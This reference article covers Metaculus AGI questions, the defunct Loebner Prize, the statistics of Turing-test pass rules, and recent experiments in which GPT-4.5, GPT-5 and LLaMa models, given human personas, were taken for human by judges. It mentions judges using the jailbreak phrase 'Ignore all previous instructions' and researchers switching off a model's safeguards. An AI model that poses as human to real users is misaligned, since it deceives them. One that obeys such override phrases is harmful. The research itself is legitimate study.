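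Both questions can resolve without a public test. The weakly general question resolves through a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the conditions. If people dispute this, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith decide by majority vote. The harder question resolves through a demonstration, a statement from the developers or a vote of such a committee, whichever comes first. For both questions, the official date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities. If a committee ruled in 2029 that a model announced in 2027 had qualified, the answer would be 2027.

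The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity, gave its participants a list of conditions very similar to the harder list. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the market's creator worries that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new capabilities for itself, could satisfy every condition on the harder list. The market will resolve according to the creator's own judgment, based on whether they feel comfortable calling the system that meets the conditions AGI.

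### Which conditions models have met

Models have done best on the written exams. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the required level. GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on Winogrande, just short of the 90 that the question requires, though researchers had already exceeded 90 with models trained specially on such problems. Newer general models would very probably exceed 90 too. Google reported in December 2023 that its Gemini Ultra model averaged 90 per cent on the MMLU exam.

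Outsiders cannot check that a model has seen fewer than ten SAT exams, because developers rarely disclose their training data, and a model trained on much of the web has quite possibly seen more. The minimum of 75 per cent in every MMLU subject is stricter than it sounds, because the exam contains faulty questions, more in some subjects than in others. A model that knew the material perfectly would still lose marks wherever the answer key is wrong.

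Go-Explore, a program built for games of this type, had beaten Montezuma's Revenge by 2021, but only after billions of frames of play, compared with about 22 million in a hundred hours at 60 frames a second. It also could not hold a conversation or sit an exam. Nobody seems to have shown a general AI system building the Ferrari.

Both questions were still open in July 2026, so Metaculus had not found that any single system met every condition on either list, even though most of the exams had long been too easy for frontier models.

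### What the silver medal required

The Turing condition for weakly general AI refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer exists. Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, agreed in 1990 to fund an annual Turing test, and the first took place in Boston the next year. A bronze medal went each year to the most human-like program. According to the Loebner Prize's own page, this meant the best entry relative to the others, however good or bad it was in absolute terms, so a bronze medal was never evidence of a pass. No program ever won the silver medal, which came with $25,000 and required fooling the judges by text, or the gold medal, which came with $100,000 and required sound and vision too.

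From 2010 to 2018 the Loebner Prize final usually had four judges, four programs and four human confederates. In each of four rounds, a judge typed to a program and a confederate at the same time for 25 minutes, then decided which was the computer. University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) shows that the programs of that era were far from winning silver. The organisers chose the finalists by asking the entries fixed questions, including "What letter comes after T?" and "Which is larger, an ant or an anteater?" None of the four programs that got through fooled a judge in the final. A junior panel of four school pupils, who had only ten minutes per round, also identified the machine every time.

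Sources disagree on how many judges a program needed to fool. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that the silver medal required fooling half of them, but one of the four judges in 2014, writing in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*, put the requirement at three out of four. In its live coverage of the 2015 contest, the BBC reported that fooling half the judges would win the $100,000 grand prize and end the competition for good. The organisers may have changed the rules over the years, or reporters may have mixed up the medals.

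With four judges, the difference is between fooling two and fooling three, which is a serious gap for a composite question. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would fool each judge half the time, so it would fool two on average. The phrase "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" could therefore describe a test that a perfect imitator usually passes or one that it usually fails. The word "reliably" makes the problem worse, because even a perfect imitator will sometimes fail when judges can only guess.

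The contest's judges were also not always as expert as its name suggests. The 2014 panel consisted of two computer scientists, a writer who lectured in psychology, and James May, a presenter of the television programme *Top Gear*, who was filming a segment about robots taking over the world. The 2011 panel included a robotics professor and a writer for a popular magazine. A faithful copy of the silver test could use similar judges, who would easily tell the chatbots of 2014 from people but might struggle to do so with a language model.

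The traditional format ended in 2018. The 2019 edition was part of a public outreach event in Swansea, with 17 chatbots on show and workshops for more than 200 schoolchildren, according to AISB (2019), the British AI society that ran the contest in its last years. Visitors knew they were talking to machines and no hidden humans took part, so it wasn't a Turing test. The prize was defunct by 2020.

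In September 2021 somebody nevertheless opened Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). It attracted five forecasters, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" on 27 October, presumably because there was no longer a prize to award. The weakly general question avoided this outcome because it requires a test "of the type" that would win silver, which any organiser can recreate. However, someone has to decide whether a new test is similar enough, without a current rulebook to compare it with.

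Two smaller Metaculus questions depend on the silver standard. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed to new predictions by December 2024 and was awaiting resolution. *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) is about the time between a silver pass and the development of AGI. Its title makes sense only if the pass and AGI are separate events and the pass comes first, which differs from treating the test as a stand-in for AGI.

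### Why the last condition sets the date

A composite question resolves only when a single system meets all of its conditions, so a system that meets three of four doesn't resolve it. The resolution date can't be earlier than the date when the last condition is first met. It may be later, because different systems may meet different conditions before any one system meets them all.

Suppose that by the end of some year three of the conditions each have a 95 per cent chance of being true, and the fourth has a 50 per cent chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all four is

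0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.50 ≈ 0.43,

or about 43 per cent. A forecaster who looks at the list and notices that three of the four items are nearly done may well give a much higher figure.

The conditions are surely not independent, since better models tend to improve at several tasks together. But however the conditions are related, the chance of meeting all four is between 35 and 50 per cent. It cannot exceed 50 per cent because the hard condition alone fails half the time. It is lowest, at 35 per cent, if the failures never overlap, because their probabilities (5, 5, 5 and 50 per cent) then add up to 65 per cent.

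If all three easy conditions became certain, the combined probability would rise only from 43 to 50 per cent. If the hard condition rose from 50 to 95 per cent instead, the combined probability would rise to about 81 per cent. A forecaster should therefore revise the forecast a lot after a convincing result on the hardest condition, but hardly at all after another model gets an excellent exam score.

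When the conditions are about equally hard, the median date for the composite question is later than the median for any single condition. If four independent conditions each have an even chance of being met by 2030, the chance that all four are met by then is one in sixteen, so the composite median is well after 2030. People who know that half of all forecasters expect each task by 2030 could easily miss this.

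The slowest condition can come last because nobody bothers to test it, even if it isn't the most difficult. No company earns anything by showing that its newest model can explore a 1980s Atari game within 100 hours or assemble a model Ferrari. Developers also abandon old benchmarks once their models do well on them, so a composite question written in 2020 depends on tasks that fewer people care about each year. The clause that accepts a credible statement from the developers helps, but a developer would still have to want to make one.

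*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an online essay written when GPT-4 was the newest OpenAI model, argues that of the four conditions for weakly general AI, the Turing test is the hardest to meet because it is the only adversarial one. An exam has fixed questions, and a model can do badly on a few and still get 90 per cent, whereas a judge who notices one weakness can spend the rest of the session on it. The essay argues that a suitably trained GPT-4 would probably be indistinguishable from a person on the 20 fixed questions of the Loebner contest's 2018 selection round, which allowed no follow-up, but a long way from surviving the final.

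The author's other evidence came from a website called Human or Not, where strangers chat for two minutes and then guess whether they were talking to a bot. In the author's experience, even an unpractised judge could usually tell in that time, unless the human was pretending to be a bot, whereas the Loebner final had "100 minutes of questioning by expert judges". This comparison somewhat overstates the contrast, because the 100 minutes are the sum of four separate sessions. Each judge had 25 minutes, split between a program and a person, and reached a verdict alone. The judges were also not always experts.

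The essay also discusses how a chatbot can fail by knowing too much. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, observed that a program which gives the exact population of Norway seems less human than one with "no idea". According to the essay, developers could fix this fairly easily with further training, or perhaps with instructions alone, if the model could otherwise pass for human. An ordinary chatbot without this preparation would still fail. The Turing condition may therefore take longer to meet partly because someone has to prepare a model specially for it, which depends more on developers' effort than on the model's intelligence.

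A different condition may be the slowest to be met. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader bet NO because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. The market was to resolve on the agreement of "industry experts", so the trader was relying on those experts to read Metaculus's list strictly. The trader's view has become more plausible since the essay appeared. The essay's argument rests on how badly chatbots of the GPT-4 period coped with determined questioning. Language models have since become better at imitating people, but that does not in itself make it easier for them to learn an unfamiliar game within a strict limit of 100 hours.

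Still, the essay's central argument does not depend on any particular model. The game has a fixed number of rooms, so a developer could work directly on completing it, while judges in a Turing test can change their questions as soon as the old ones stop working. If developers tried equally hard at all four conditions, the Turing test would probably be the last to be met, at least with capable judges. In practice, the game may be last because developers have neglected it. On the harder list, the best guess for the last condition is the car, since it needs a robot with deft hands as well as a capable model. If the car is last, the date quoted for the first general AI system is mainly a forecast about robotics.

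## How hard each pass rule is

The Turing condition may be met early or late depending on the pass rule, because the rules differ widely. One way to compare them is to consider a perfect imitator, a machine so human in conversation that judges can only guess. Such a machine ought to pass any sensible test, and in Turing's game it would fool the judge half the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) treats this 50 per cent as the ceiling, since a machine that only imitates people should never seem more human than they do.

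Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, points out that a pass criterion is about a probability, while a test gives only a count of right and wrong verdicts. A machine of fixed ability can therefore pass one test and fail the next. The odds below are this reference's own calculations unless a source is named, and they assume that judges decide independently.

### One trial of the wager

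In a trial of the Kapor–Kurzweil wager, the computer needs a "human" verdict from two of the three judges and a median rank at least equal to that of two of the three confederates. Suppose the judges cannot tell the four candidates apart, and each judge ranks them at random and names the lowest-ranked one as the machine. Each judge is then equally likely to give the computer any rank from 1 to 4, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely sets of three ranks.

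| Computer's median rank | Sets out of 64 | Sets in which it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (most human) | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 22 | 4 |
| 1 (least human) | 10 | 0 |

With a median of 4, the computer ties or beats every confederate. With a median of 3, it can be behind at most one confederate, because a median of 4 requires first place from at least two of the three judges, and each judge gives only one first place. With a median of 1, at least two judges have called the computer a machine.

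With a median of 2, the computer passes only if two confederates also have medians of 2 or less, which is possible only if one judge ranked the computer third or fourth. That is true of 18 of the 22 sets. In those 18, the confederates' ranks meet the condition two times in nine, which gives 18 × 2/9 = 4 passes.

A perfect imitator therefore passes 36 times in 64, or 56 per cent of the time. A real person taking the computer's place would do no better under the same conditions.

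Almost all the difficulty is in the rank test. A perfect imitator would pass the verdict test 84 per cent of the time, but to pass the rank test it must finish in the upper half of four equally convincing candidates. Even with hundreds of judges, still ranking at random, the pass rate would rise only to about 63 per cent, and it would exceed 50 per cent only because tied medians count in the computer's favour.

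A weaker machine does much worse. If each judge spots it half the time, and otherwise places it at random among the top three, it passes about 30 per cent of trials. That falls to about 12 per cent if each judge spots it 70 per cent of the time.

### Combining three trials

The wager's rules don't say how many of a session's trials the computer must pass. For a perfect imitator and three independent trials, the chance of passing the session is

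- 18 per cent if it must pass all three,
- 59 per cent if it must pass two,
- 92 per cent if one is enough.

The committee's choice of method could therefore decide the bet. Under the most lenient method, a machine that judges spot half the time would pass 66 per cent of sessions, more than a perfect imitator would pass under either of the other two.

The trials may not be independent, however. Kurzweil doesn't make clear whether each trial has new judges. If the same judges met the same confederates again, they would probably carry over some of their opinions, so the trials would tend to agree. This would pull all three percentages towards 56. If the trials always agreed, the method of combining them wouldn't matter, and the second and third trials would add no information.

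Early sessions give the machine more chances to pass, but the Long Now Foundation can refuse to run more than two before the final one. With three sessions, a perfect imitator would win at least one 93 per cent of the time if each session required two passes out of three, but only 44 per cent of the time if each required three out of three. Even someone certain that perfect imitators would exist by 2029 would therefore have reason to doubt that Kurzweil will win the bet.

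### The Metaculus rule is far easier on a perfect imitator

Barnett's question about a long, informed, adversarial test requires half the judges to rate the machine as more human than a fifth of the confederates. With five confederates and ten judges who each name one suspected machine, the machine passes if no more than five judges name it. If the machine is a perfect imitator, judges can only guess, and each has a one in six chance of naming it. It would then get fewer than two votes on average and pass 99.8 per cent of the time.

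A machine that each judge spots half the time passes 62 per cent of these tests, and one that each judge spots 70 per cent of the time passes 15 per cent. A judge who guesses would spot the machine half the time in Turing's game, but only one time in six when there are six candidates. Judges who spot it half the time among six have therefore clearly noticed something, yet the machine is still more likely than not to pass.

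Small choices by the organisers change these odds. With a single confederate, a perfect imitator passes only 62 per cent of the time, because judges have two candidates to guess between. Six confederates make the test slightly harder than five, because a fifth of six is more than one and the machine has to outrank two people. With six confederates and full rankings from the judges, a perfect imitator passes 96 per cent of the time. The number of judges also matters, because a tie counts as a pass. If judges spot a machine half the time, adding an eleventh judge to the five-confederate test lowers its chance of passing from 62 to 50 per cent.

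The table lists these rules alongside some older ones. For the Loebner Prize and the 30 per cent rule, each judge is assumed to choose between one machine and one human.

| Pass rule | Judges can only guess | Judges spot the machine 50% of the time | Judges spot the machine 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager, one trial | 56% | 30% | 12% |
| Wager, all three trials | 18% | 3% | under 1% |
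| Wager, two of three trials | 59% | 22% | 4% |
| Wager, any one of three trials | 92% | 66% | 33% |
| Metaculus, ten judges and five confederates | 99.8% | 62% | 15% |
| Loebner silver, fool two of four judges | 69% | 69% | 35% |
| Loebner silver, fool three of four judges | 31% | 31% | 8% |
| Fool 30% of 12 judges | 93% | 93% | 51% |

On either account of the Loebner silver medal, a perfect imitator's result would depend heavily on luck. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* says it is unclear how the organisers allowed for this. Someone will also have to decide whether "reliably" in the question on weakly general AI means one contest or several.

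The last row uses Turing's 70 per cent line as a pass rule. A machine exactly on that line has about an even chance of passing. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) calls a 30 per cent bar for fooling judges too low. It proposes 50 per cent when judges choose between a machine and a human, and proposes that no judge should recognise the machine when judges meet one candidate at a time.

The second proposal is too strict, because people would fail it. In Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges who met one candidate at a time identified real people as human only 67 per cent of the time. At that rate, a person facing ten judges would convince all of them about one time in fifty. *The Meta-Turing Test* says that convincing 90 per cent of judges might be enough, but a person would do that only about one time in nine.

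Giunti proposes a better rule for this format, which is that judges should take the machine for human at least as often as they take people for human. When every judge must choose between one machine and one person, this is the same as requiring 50 per cent. When judges meet candidates separately, the required rate can be well above 50 per cent. GPT-4 reached 54 per cent in the 2024 experiment, so it passed a fixed 50 per cent rule but failed Giunti's, because judges took the people for human more often. The difference in format also undermines a well-known claim about Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that judges at the Royal Society took for human 10 times out of 30 in 2014. Its supporters compared the result with Turing's 30 per cent. Giunti objects that Turing's figure did not apply, because those judges could call both candidates human or both machines.

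### When a pass means that nobody proved a difference

Researchers rarely require a machine to reach 50 per cent, since a perfect imitator would fall just short of it about half the time. They usually ask whether the judges did significantly better than chance, meaning better than luck would easily explain. A perfect imitator is more likely to pass under this rule, but the test also becomes easier when there are fewer judges.

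*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish with a pass rule fixed in advance: the judges' accuracy must not differ significantly from chance. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, which is about as close to chance as possible, and the researchers declared a pass. But if all 36 judges had reached a decision, the rule would have allowed up to 23 correct verdicts. A machine that judges spot 60 per cent of the time would then pass about three times in four, and one spotted 70 per cent of the time about one time in four.

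With ten judges, a machine would pass the same statistical test as long as no more than eight judges were right. It would have an 85 per cent chance of passing if judges spot it 70 per cent of the time, and would still pass more often than not if they spot it 80 per cent of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2024) warn that a machine might appear to pass because the experiment is too small or the judges are guessing at random. To guard against this, they test ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, alongside the modern models. If judges can't reliably tell ELIZA from a person, nobody should credit the other machines with a pass. Jones and Bergen repeated this check in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), where judges compared a machine and a person side by side.

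The check shows only that judges can detect a very poor imitator. In one part of the 2025 experiment, judges chose a version of GPT-4.5 with minimal instructions over the real person in 32 of 76 games, or 42 per cent. This was not significantly below chance on the usual 5 per cent standard, but the same percentage over about 110 games would have been. With more games, the machine could therefore have failed without performing any worse.

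A rule could avoid this by putting the burden of proof on the machine's side. The organisers would name in advance the highest rate of correct identification that would count as a pass, say 60 per cent, and require results that rule out a higher rate. With about 150 independent verdicts, a perfect imitator would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of passing, while a machine that judges spot 60 per cent of the time would have only a 5 per cent chance. Under such a rule, a larger panel would make a good machine more likely to pass, rather than making a mediocre one less likely to.

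### How many judges would be enough

Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that Turing's "average interrogator" is a mathematical abstraction that combines the judgments of many people, not any one person's opinion. If so, the test is meant to measure an average, and a handful of judges gives a poor estimate of it. In an example Giunti gives, Restrepo Echavarría had ten people question GPT-4 and a human, and nine of them identified both correctly. He concluded that the idea that GPT-4 passes could safely be rejected, because judges who were guessing would produce that result less than 1 per cent of the time.

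Giunti answers that this is not the probability that GPT-4 passes, and that a significance test must also count all other results at least as unlikely, which raises the figure to about 2 per cent. At the common 5 per cent standard, nine correct identifications out of ten are consistent with any true rate from 56 to 99 per cent. At the stricter 1 per cent standard, the range is 49 to 99 per cent. This includes the 50 per cent expected for a perfect imitator, so GPT-4 could still be one. Ten judges were enough to make a pass look unlikely, but too few for Giunti to learn much about how human GPT-4 seemed.

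The closer a machine is to the pass mark, the more judges are needed. Under a rule like Barnett's, a machine passes if at least half the judges fail to identify it. If judges spot the machine 70 per cent of the time, 15 of them are enough to keep the chance of a wrong pass to about 5 per cent. At 60 per cent it takes nearly 70 judges, and at 55 per cent about 270. Three judges, as in the wager, can do little more than separate a very poor machine from an excellent one.

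Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. Barnett's question requires only one pass and doesn't limit the number of tests. A machine with a 15 per cent chance of passing each test has a 56 per cent chance of passing at least one of five, and an 80 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten. Older contests had the same weakness. If a quarter of all judges would have mistaken Elbot for a human, it had a 35 per cent chance of meeting the 30 per cent rule in any one contest with 12 judges, and a 73 per cent chance of meeting it at least once in three such contests.

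Organisers can compensate for repeated attempts if they know how many there will be. To keep the risk of a wrong pass to 5 per cent over ten tests, they must cut the risk in each test to about half a per cent. If judges spot the machine 70 per cent of the time, that takes 39 judges per test instead of 15. But nobody can make this adjustment for a question that stays open until 2100, particularly if teams whose machines fail do not publish.

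All these panel sizes also assume that the judges' verdicts are independent, which isn't quite true when judges question the same confederates. One confederate who types stiffly or has a bad day may lose the human side several votes. If any two judges' verdicts have a correlation of 0.1, a panel of 70 gives about as much information as nine independent judges, and no panel, however large, can give more than ten independent judges would. An organiser with 70 judges would therefore do better to divide them among many confederates than to have them all question the same five.

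## How current models do against these rules

Nobody seems to have held a session under the wager's rules or Barnett's, so the evidence on current models comes from academic experiments with much shorter conversations. The most informative are in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The March 2025 preprint included only five-minute games, and the May 2026 journal version adds a 15-minute test. Nearly 500 people took turns as judge and confederate, so the results don't depend on a few confederates questioned by every judge.

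### Five-minute games

For the five-minute games, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as confederate. The judge had a split screen with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and knew that there was one of each. The judge wrote first, and then each side could send one message of up to 300 characters at a time. The machine's replies came after a delay based on the length of the messages, so its speed would not give it away.

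After five minutes at most, the judge said which candidate they thought was human and gave a reason. The final data cover 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes, so a typical judge decided after about four replies from each candidate.

The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA as a check on the judges. Jones and Bergen gave all the language models a basic prompt, telling them that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. The prompt also included a description of the game's rules and screen and a summary of recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 also received a persona prompt, with instructions on which human character to play and how to write. The character was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and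 Bergen chose this persona prompt and the two models after trying five prompts and seven models in a pilot study.

The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Online workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
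| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human in 73 per cent of games, more than the 50 per cent expected of a perfect imitator. They could in a sense tell it apart from a person, since the opposite answers would usually have been right, but they drew the wrong conclusion. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each candidate with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. They suggest that the confederates might have done equally well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old too.

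This kind of advantage may disappear in a test with informed judges, who would be suspicious of a slangy teenager with little to say. The developers could write a different character, but they could no longer rely on judges expecting a machine to be polite and formal.

LLaMa-3.1's result is less secure. Jones and Bergen count it as a pass because judges did not pick the human significantly more often than chance. Student judges were right in 59 of 108 games, but 108 games are too few to rule out that such judges would be right 60 per cent of the time. If the rules had required the machine's side to show that judges would be right less than 60 per cent of the time, LLaMa-3.1 would have passed with the online workers and failed with the students, while GPT-4.5 would have passed with both.

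Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell from 73 to 36 per cent, and among the students neither model came close to 50. One could object that the person who wrote the prompt deserves much of the credit for the pass. Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions, and that a model without any would fail simply because it admits to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needs no persona prompt.

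In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen says the models can appear human but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". This limitation hardly matters for the bets, because the wager does not prohibit special preparation and Barnett's terms assume that somebody tells the machine to pretend.

ELIZA's score shows how easy Turing's 70 per cent line is to meet when the judges are ordinary people in a hurry. The 1960s program won 20 of 73 games among the online workers, and two more wins would have taken it past the line. A program can score 30 per cent by seeming too bad to be a machine. Some judges chose ELIZA because it did not behave like the AI they knew, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

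### Fifteen-minute games

Five minutes may be too short for a judge to find a model's weaknesses, so Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with 205 Prolific workers, a 15-minute limit and no option to finish early. The 396 games had a median of 22 messages in each of the two conversations, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona instead.

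Judges picked GPT-5 over the person in 89 of 150 games, or 59 per cent. They picked LLaMa-3.1 in 84 of 151, or 56 per cent, and ELIZA in 16 of 95, or 17 per cent. GPT-5's result is only marginally above chance after Jones and Bergen correct for testing several hypotheses, so the evidence that it seemed more human than people is much weaker than for GPT-4.5. But judges clearly did no better than chance against either GPT-5 or LLaMa-3.1.

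It is less clear whether the extra time helped the judges. Among online workers, LLaMa-3.1's win rate fell about nine points from 65 per cent in the five-minute games, and ELIZA's fell about eleven. Either drop could be due to chance. In the five-minute games, judges were more accurate against LLaMa-3.1 when the game lasted longer, but in the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

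If the drop was real and every tripling of the time lowered a machine's score by another nine points, LLaMa-3.1 would score about 38 per cent and GPT-5 about 42 per cent at two hours, which is a little less than two triplings of 15 minutes. This is a guess from two data points, but it shows that even a modest effect of time could turn a pass at 15 minutes into a failure at two hours. At the pace of these games, a two-hour interview would also contain at least 176 messages instead of 22, and the machine would have to keep its invented life consistent through all of them.

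### Why earlier judges caught the machine

Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party studies with the opposite result, in which judges identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. Restrepo Echavarría's study was the ten-judge test of GPT-4 that Giunti criticised. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and tried to follow Turing's own instructions closely.

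Better models are one possible reason for the change, but the instructions may matter as much. GPT-4o without a persona lost 79 per cent of its games in Jones and Bergen's study, which is fairly close to the older results. In another experiment, judges met one candidate at a time and took GPT-4o with a persona for human 77 per cent of the time. That format is easier for the machine because judges can't compare it directly with a real person. Still, such a wide gap for the same model suggests that a study without a good persona prompt is a poor measure of what the model can do.

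*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports both an easy test and a hard one. Its 72,191 "Turing-like tests", with 1,916 human judges, were the easy kind. Judges looked at finished pieces of work, such as an image caption, a word association, a list of objects in a picture or a conversation transcript, and said whether a person or a machine had produced them. In the conversation task, they correctly identified human contributions 66 per cent of the time and machine contributions 47 per cent of the time, an average of about 57 per cent, which is not far above guessing.

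These judges couldn't ask questions, so their 72,191 verdicts have little bearing on the pass rules. Zhang and colleagues also built a phone app for a live test, in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo for 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. The judges identified the machine every time. They did so even when the human players tried to write like a machine, because people were bad at it.

The judges had plenty to go on:

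- GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question about politics or violence on the ground that it was an AI program.
- It discussed technical points of chemistry and physics too easily for a layperson.
- It struggled to express feelings and values when the talk turned personal, even though it had an invented profile to draw on.
- The length and timing of its replies differed from those of someone typing on a phone.

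Most of these are matters of training and presentation. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the live test with LLaMA-3-70B and switched off its safeguards, the judges made mistakes. This follow-up had 28 judges and 188 trials of up to eight exchanges each. Detection improved with more exchanges, which is further evidence, from a small sample, that longer tests are harder for the machine.

### Questions that exposed the models

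Kapor expected a clever judge to catch the machine by asking about experiences that only someone with a body could have. In the five-minute games, questions about human experiences or the weather were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, so a model has plenty of material to imitate.

Most judges did not use their time well. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. In 19 per cent they asked whether the candidate was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although most of Turing's own sample questions did so.

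Judges were most accurate when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words or random letters, or when they tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as the classic "Ignore all previous instructions." A person reacts to such a message with confusion or a joke, whereas a model may obey it or answer too smoothly. Few judges tried either approach, so it is unclear whether the questions themselves worked or good judges happened to ask them. A developer who reads the transcripts can also prepare a model for both approaches, so an informed judge would need new ones, which is perhaps the best argument for including experts as judges.

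Judges mostly cited writing style, such as typos and informal wording, or how smoothly the conversation went as reasons for their verdicts. The most accurate verdicts, however, came from judges who noticed how directly a candidate handled questions or that a candidate didn't know something. Ignorance was good evidence that a candidate was human, since any AI could have answered. To pass, a machine has to hide most of its knowledge and correctly guess which things an ordinary person would not know.

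The students were better judges than the online workers. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they did better with all but one kind of question. Jones and Bergen think the students may have benefited from common ground, because they could ask a fellow student about campus slang or places to have lunch. The students still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students more than two-thirds of the time. The wager bars judges who know the confederates, but the committee could still choose judges and confederates of the same profession or from the same town.

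### Would experts do better?

Nobody seems to have published a live test with a panel of experts like the one Barnett requires, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In both of Jones and Bergen's experiments with online workers, and in the one with students, people who said they knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were not significantly better judges. But psychology students who rate their own knowledge highly are not the kind of experts Barnett has in mind.

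Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who were better than other judges at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones. The experts could not question anybody, so the experiment did not test the main way an expert could use two hours. Other judges did not improve significantly after a short round of training in which they learned after each answer whether they had been right.

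There is stronger evidence that the machines' text still contains signs an expert could learn to notice. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) collected written answers from people and GPT models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding. More than 3,800 people then compared a human answer with a machine answer. Some had to pick the human one and others the machine one.

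Judges who had to pick the human answer did much worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues measure sensitivity, which is zero when a judge is guessing. It fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5, or roughly from 71–78 per cent correct to 55–58 per cent, depending on how one converts the measure.

The differences between the texts shrank far less. A simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could separate human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy, and from GPT-5's with 93 per cent. GPT-5 was also a much better judge than people. It correctly linked dense punctuation and repetition to machines, and typing errors to humans.

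Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* gives word associations as the clearest example. In that task, a trained classifier recognised 91 per cent of the machine's answers, while people recognised only 47 per cent. So people who fail to spot a model have often overlooked a real difference, and a judge who had studied many transcripts might overlook less. Because the wager bans machine help, the judge would have to study them beforehand.

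None of this guarantees that experts would win. Typing errors and punctuation are easy to change with a prompt, and a developer who knew that experts looked for them would do so. Zhao and colleagues also used single written answers, so their judges and models could not respond to each other. Their most direct evidence that experience helps is that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answer, though not the human's.

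Zhao and colleagues also found that the wording of the judge's task matters. With GPT-5, people did better when asked to find the machine (a sensitivity of 0.77) than when asked to find the human (0.27). Jones and Bergen asked their judges to pick the human. If the effect carries over to conversation, an organiser who asked judges to pick the machine might get a lower score for the same model.

### The results against each criterion

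The table sets the best results so far beside the main criteria.

| Criterion | Closest result | Status | Requirements that remain untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's line: an average judge is right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | Judges were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 44% against LLaMa-3.1, both with a persona | Met | None |
| Loebner silver: fool two or three of four judges in 25-minute rounds | GPT-5 won 59% of 15-minute games | Not attempted, probably within reach | The last ten minutes; passing "reliably" |
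| Kapor–Kurzweil wager: two of three judges, plus the rank test | Same | Not attempted | Two-hour interviews; ranking against three confederates |
| Barnett's Metaculus question: half the judges rank the machine above a fifth of the confederates | Same, which is above the 50% needed with one confederate | Not met | Two hours; expert judges; expert, motivated confederates |
| Turing condition for the first general AI system | No live conversation with pictures and sound | Not met | Two hours; motivated confederates; images and audio |

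Turing's 70 per cent threshold is the only one that a model has clearly met. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 met it across all games even without a persona, although the students correctly identified each of them slightly more than 70 per cent of the time. His other possible pass rule compares errors about the machine with errors in the man-and-woman game, but Jones and Bergen did not collect data on the man-and-woman game.

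Of the remaining rules, the one for the silver medal is the closest to being met. The Loebner final had the same side-by-side format, and its 25 minutes aren't much longer than 15. If GPT-5 kept its 59 per cent, it would fool at least two of four judges in about 81 per cent of contests and at least three in about 46 per cent. That is better than a perfect imitator would do, but whether it is "reliable" is a matter of opinion. No one can settle this by entering the contest, which is defunct. Rob Wortham, a co-director of the society that hosted it, told Biever (2023), in *The Easy Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail*, that it ended because Loebner had died and the money had run out.

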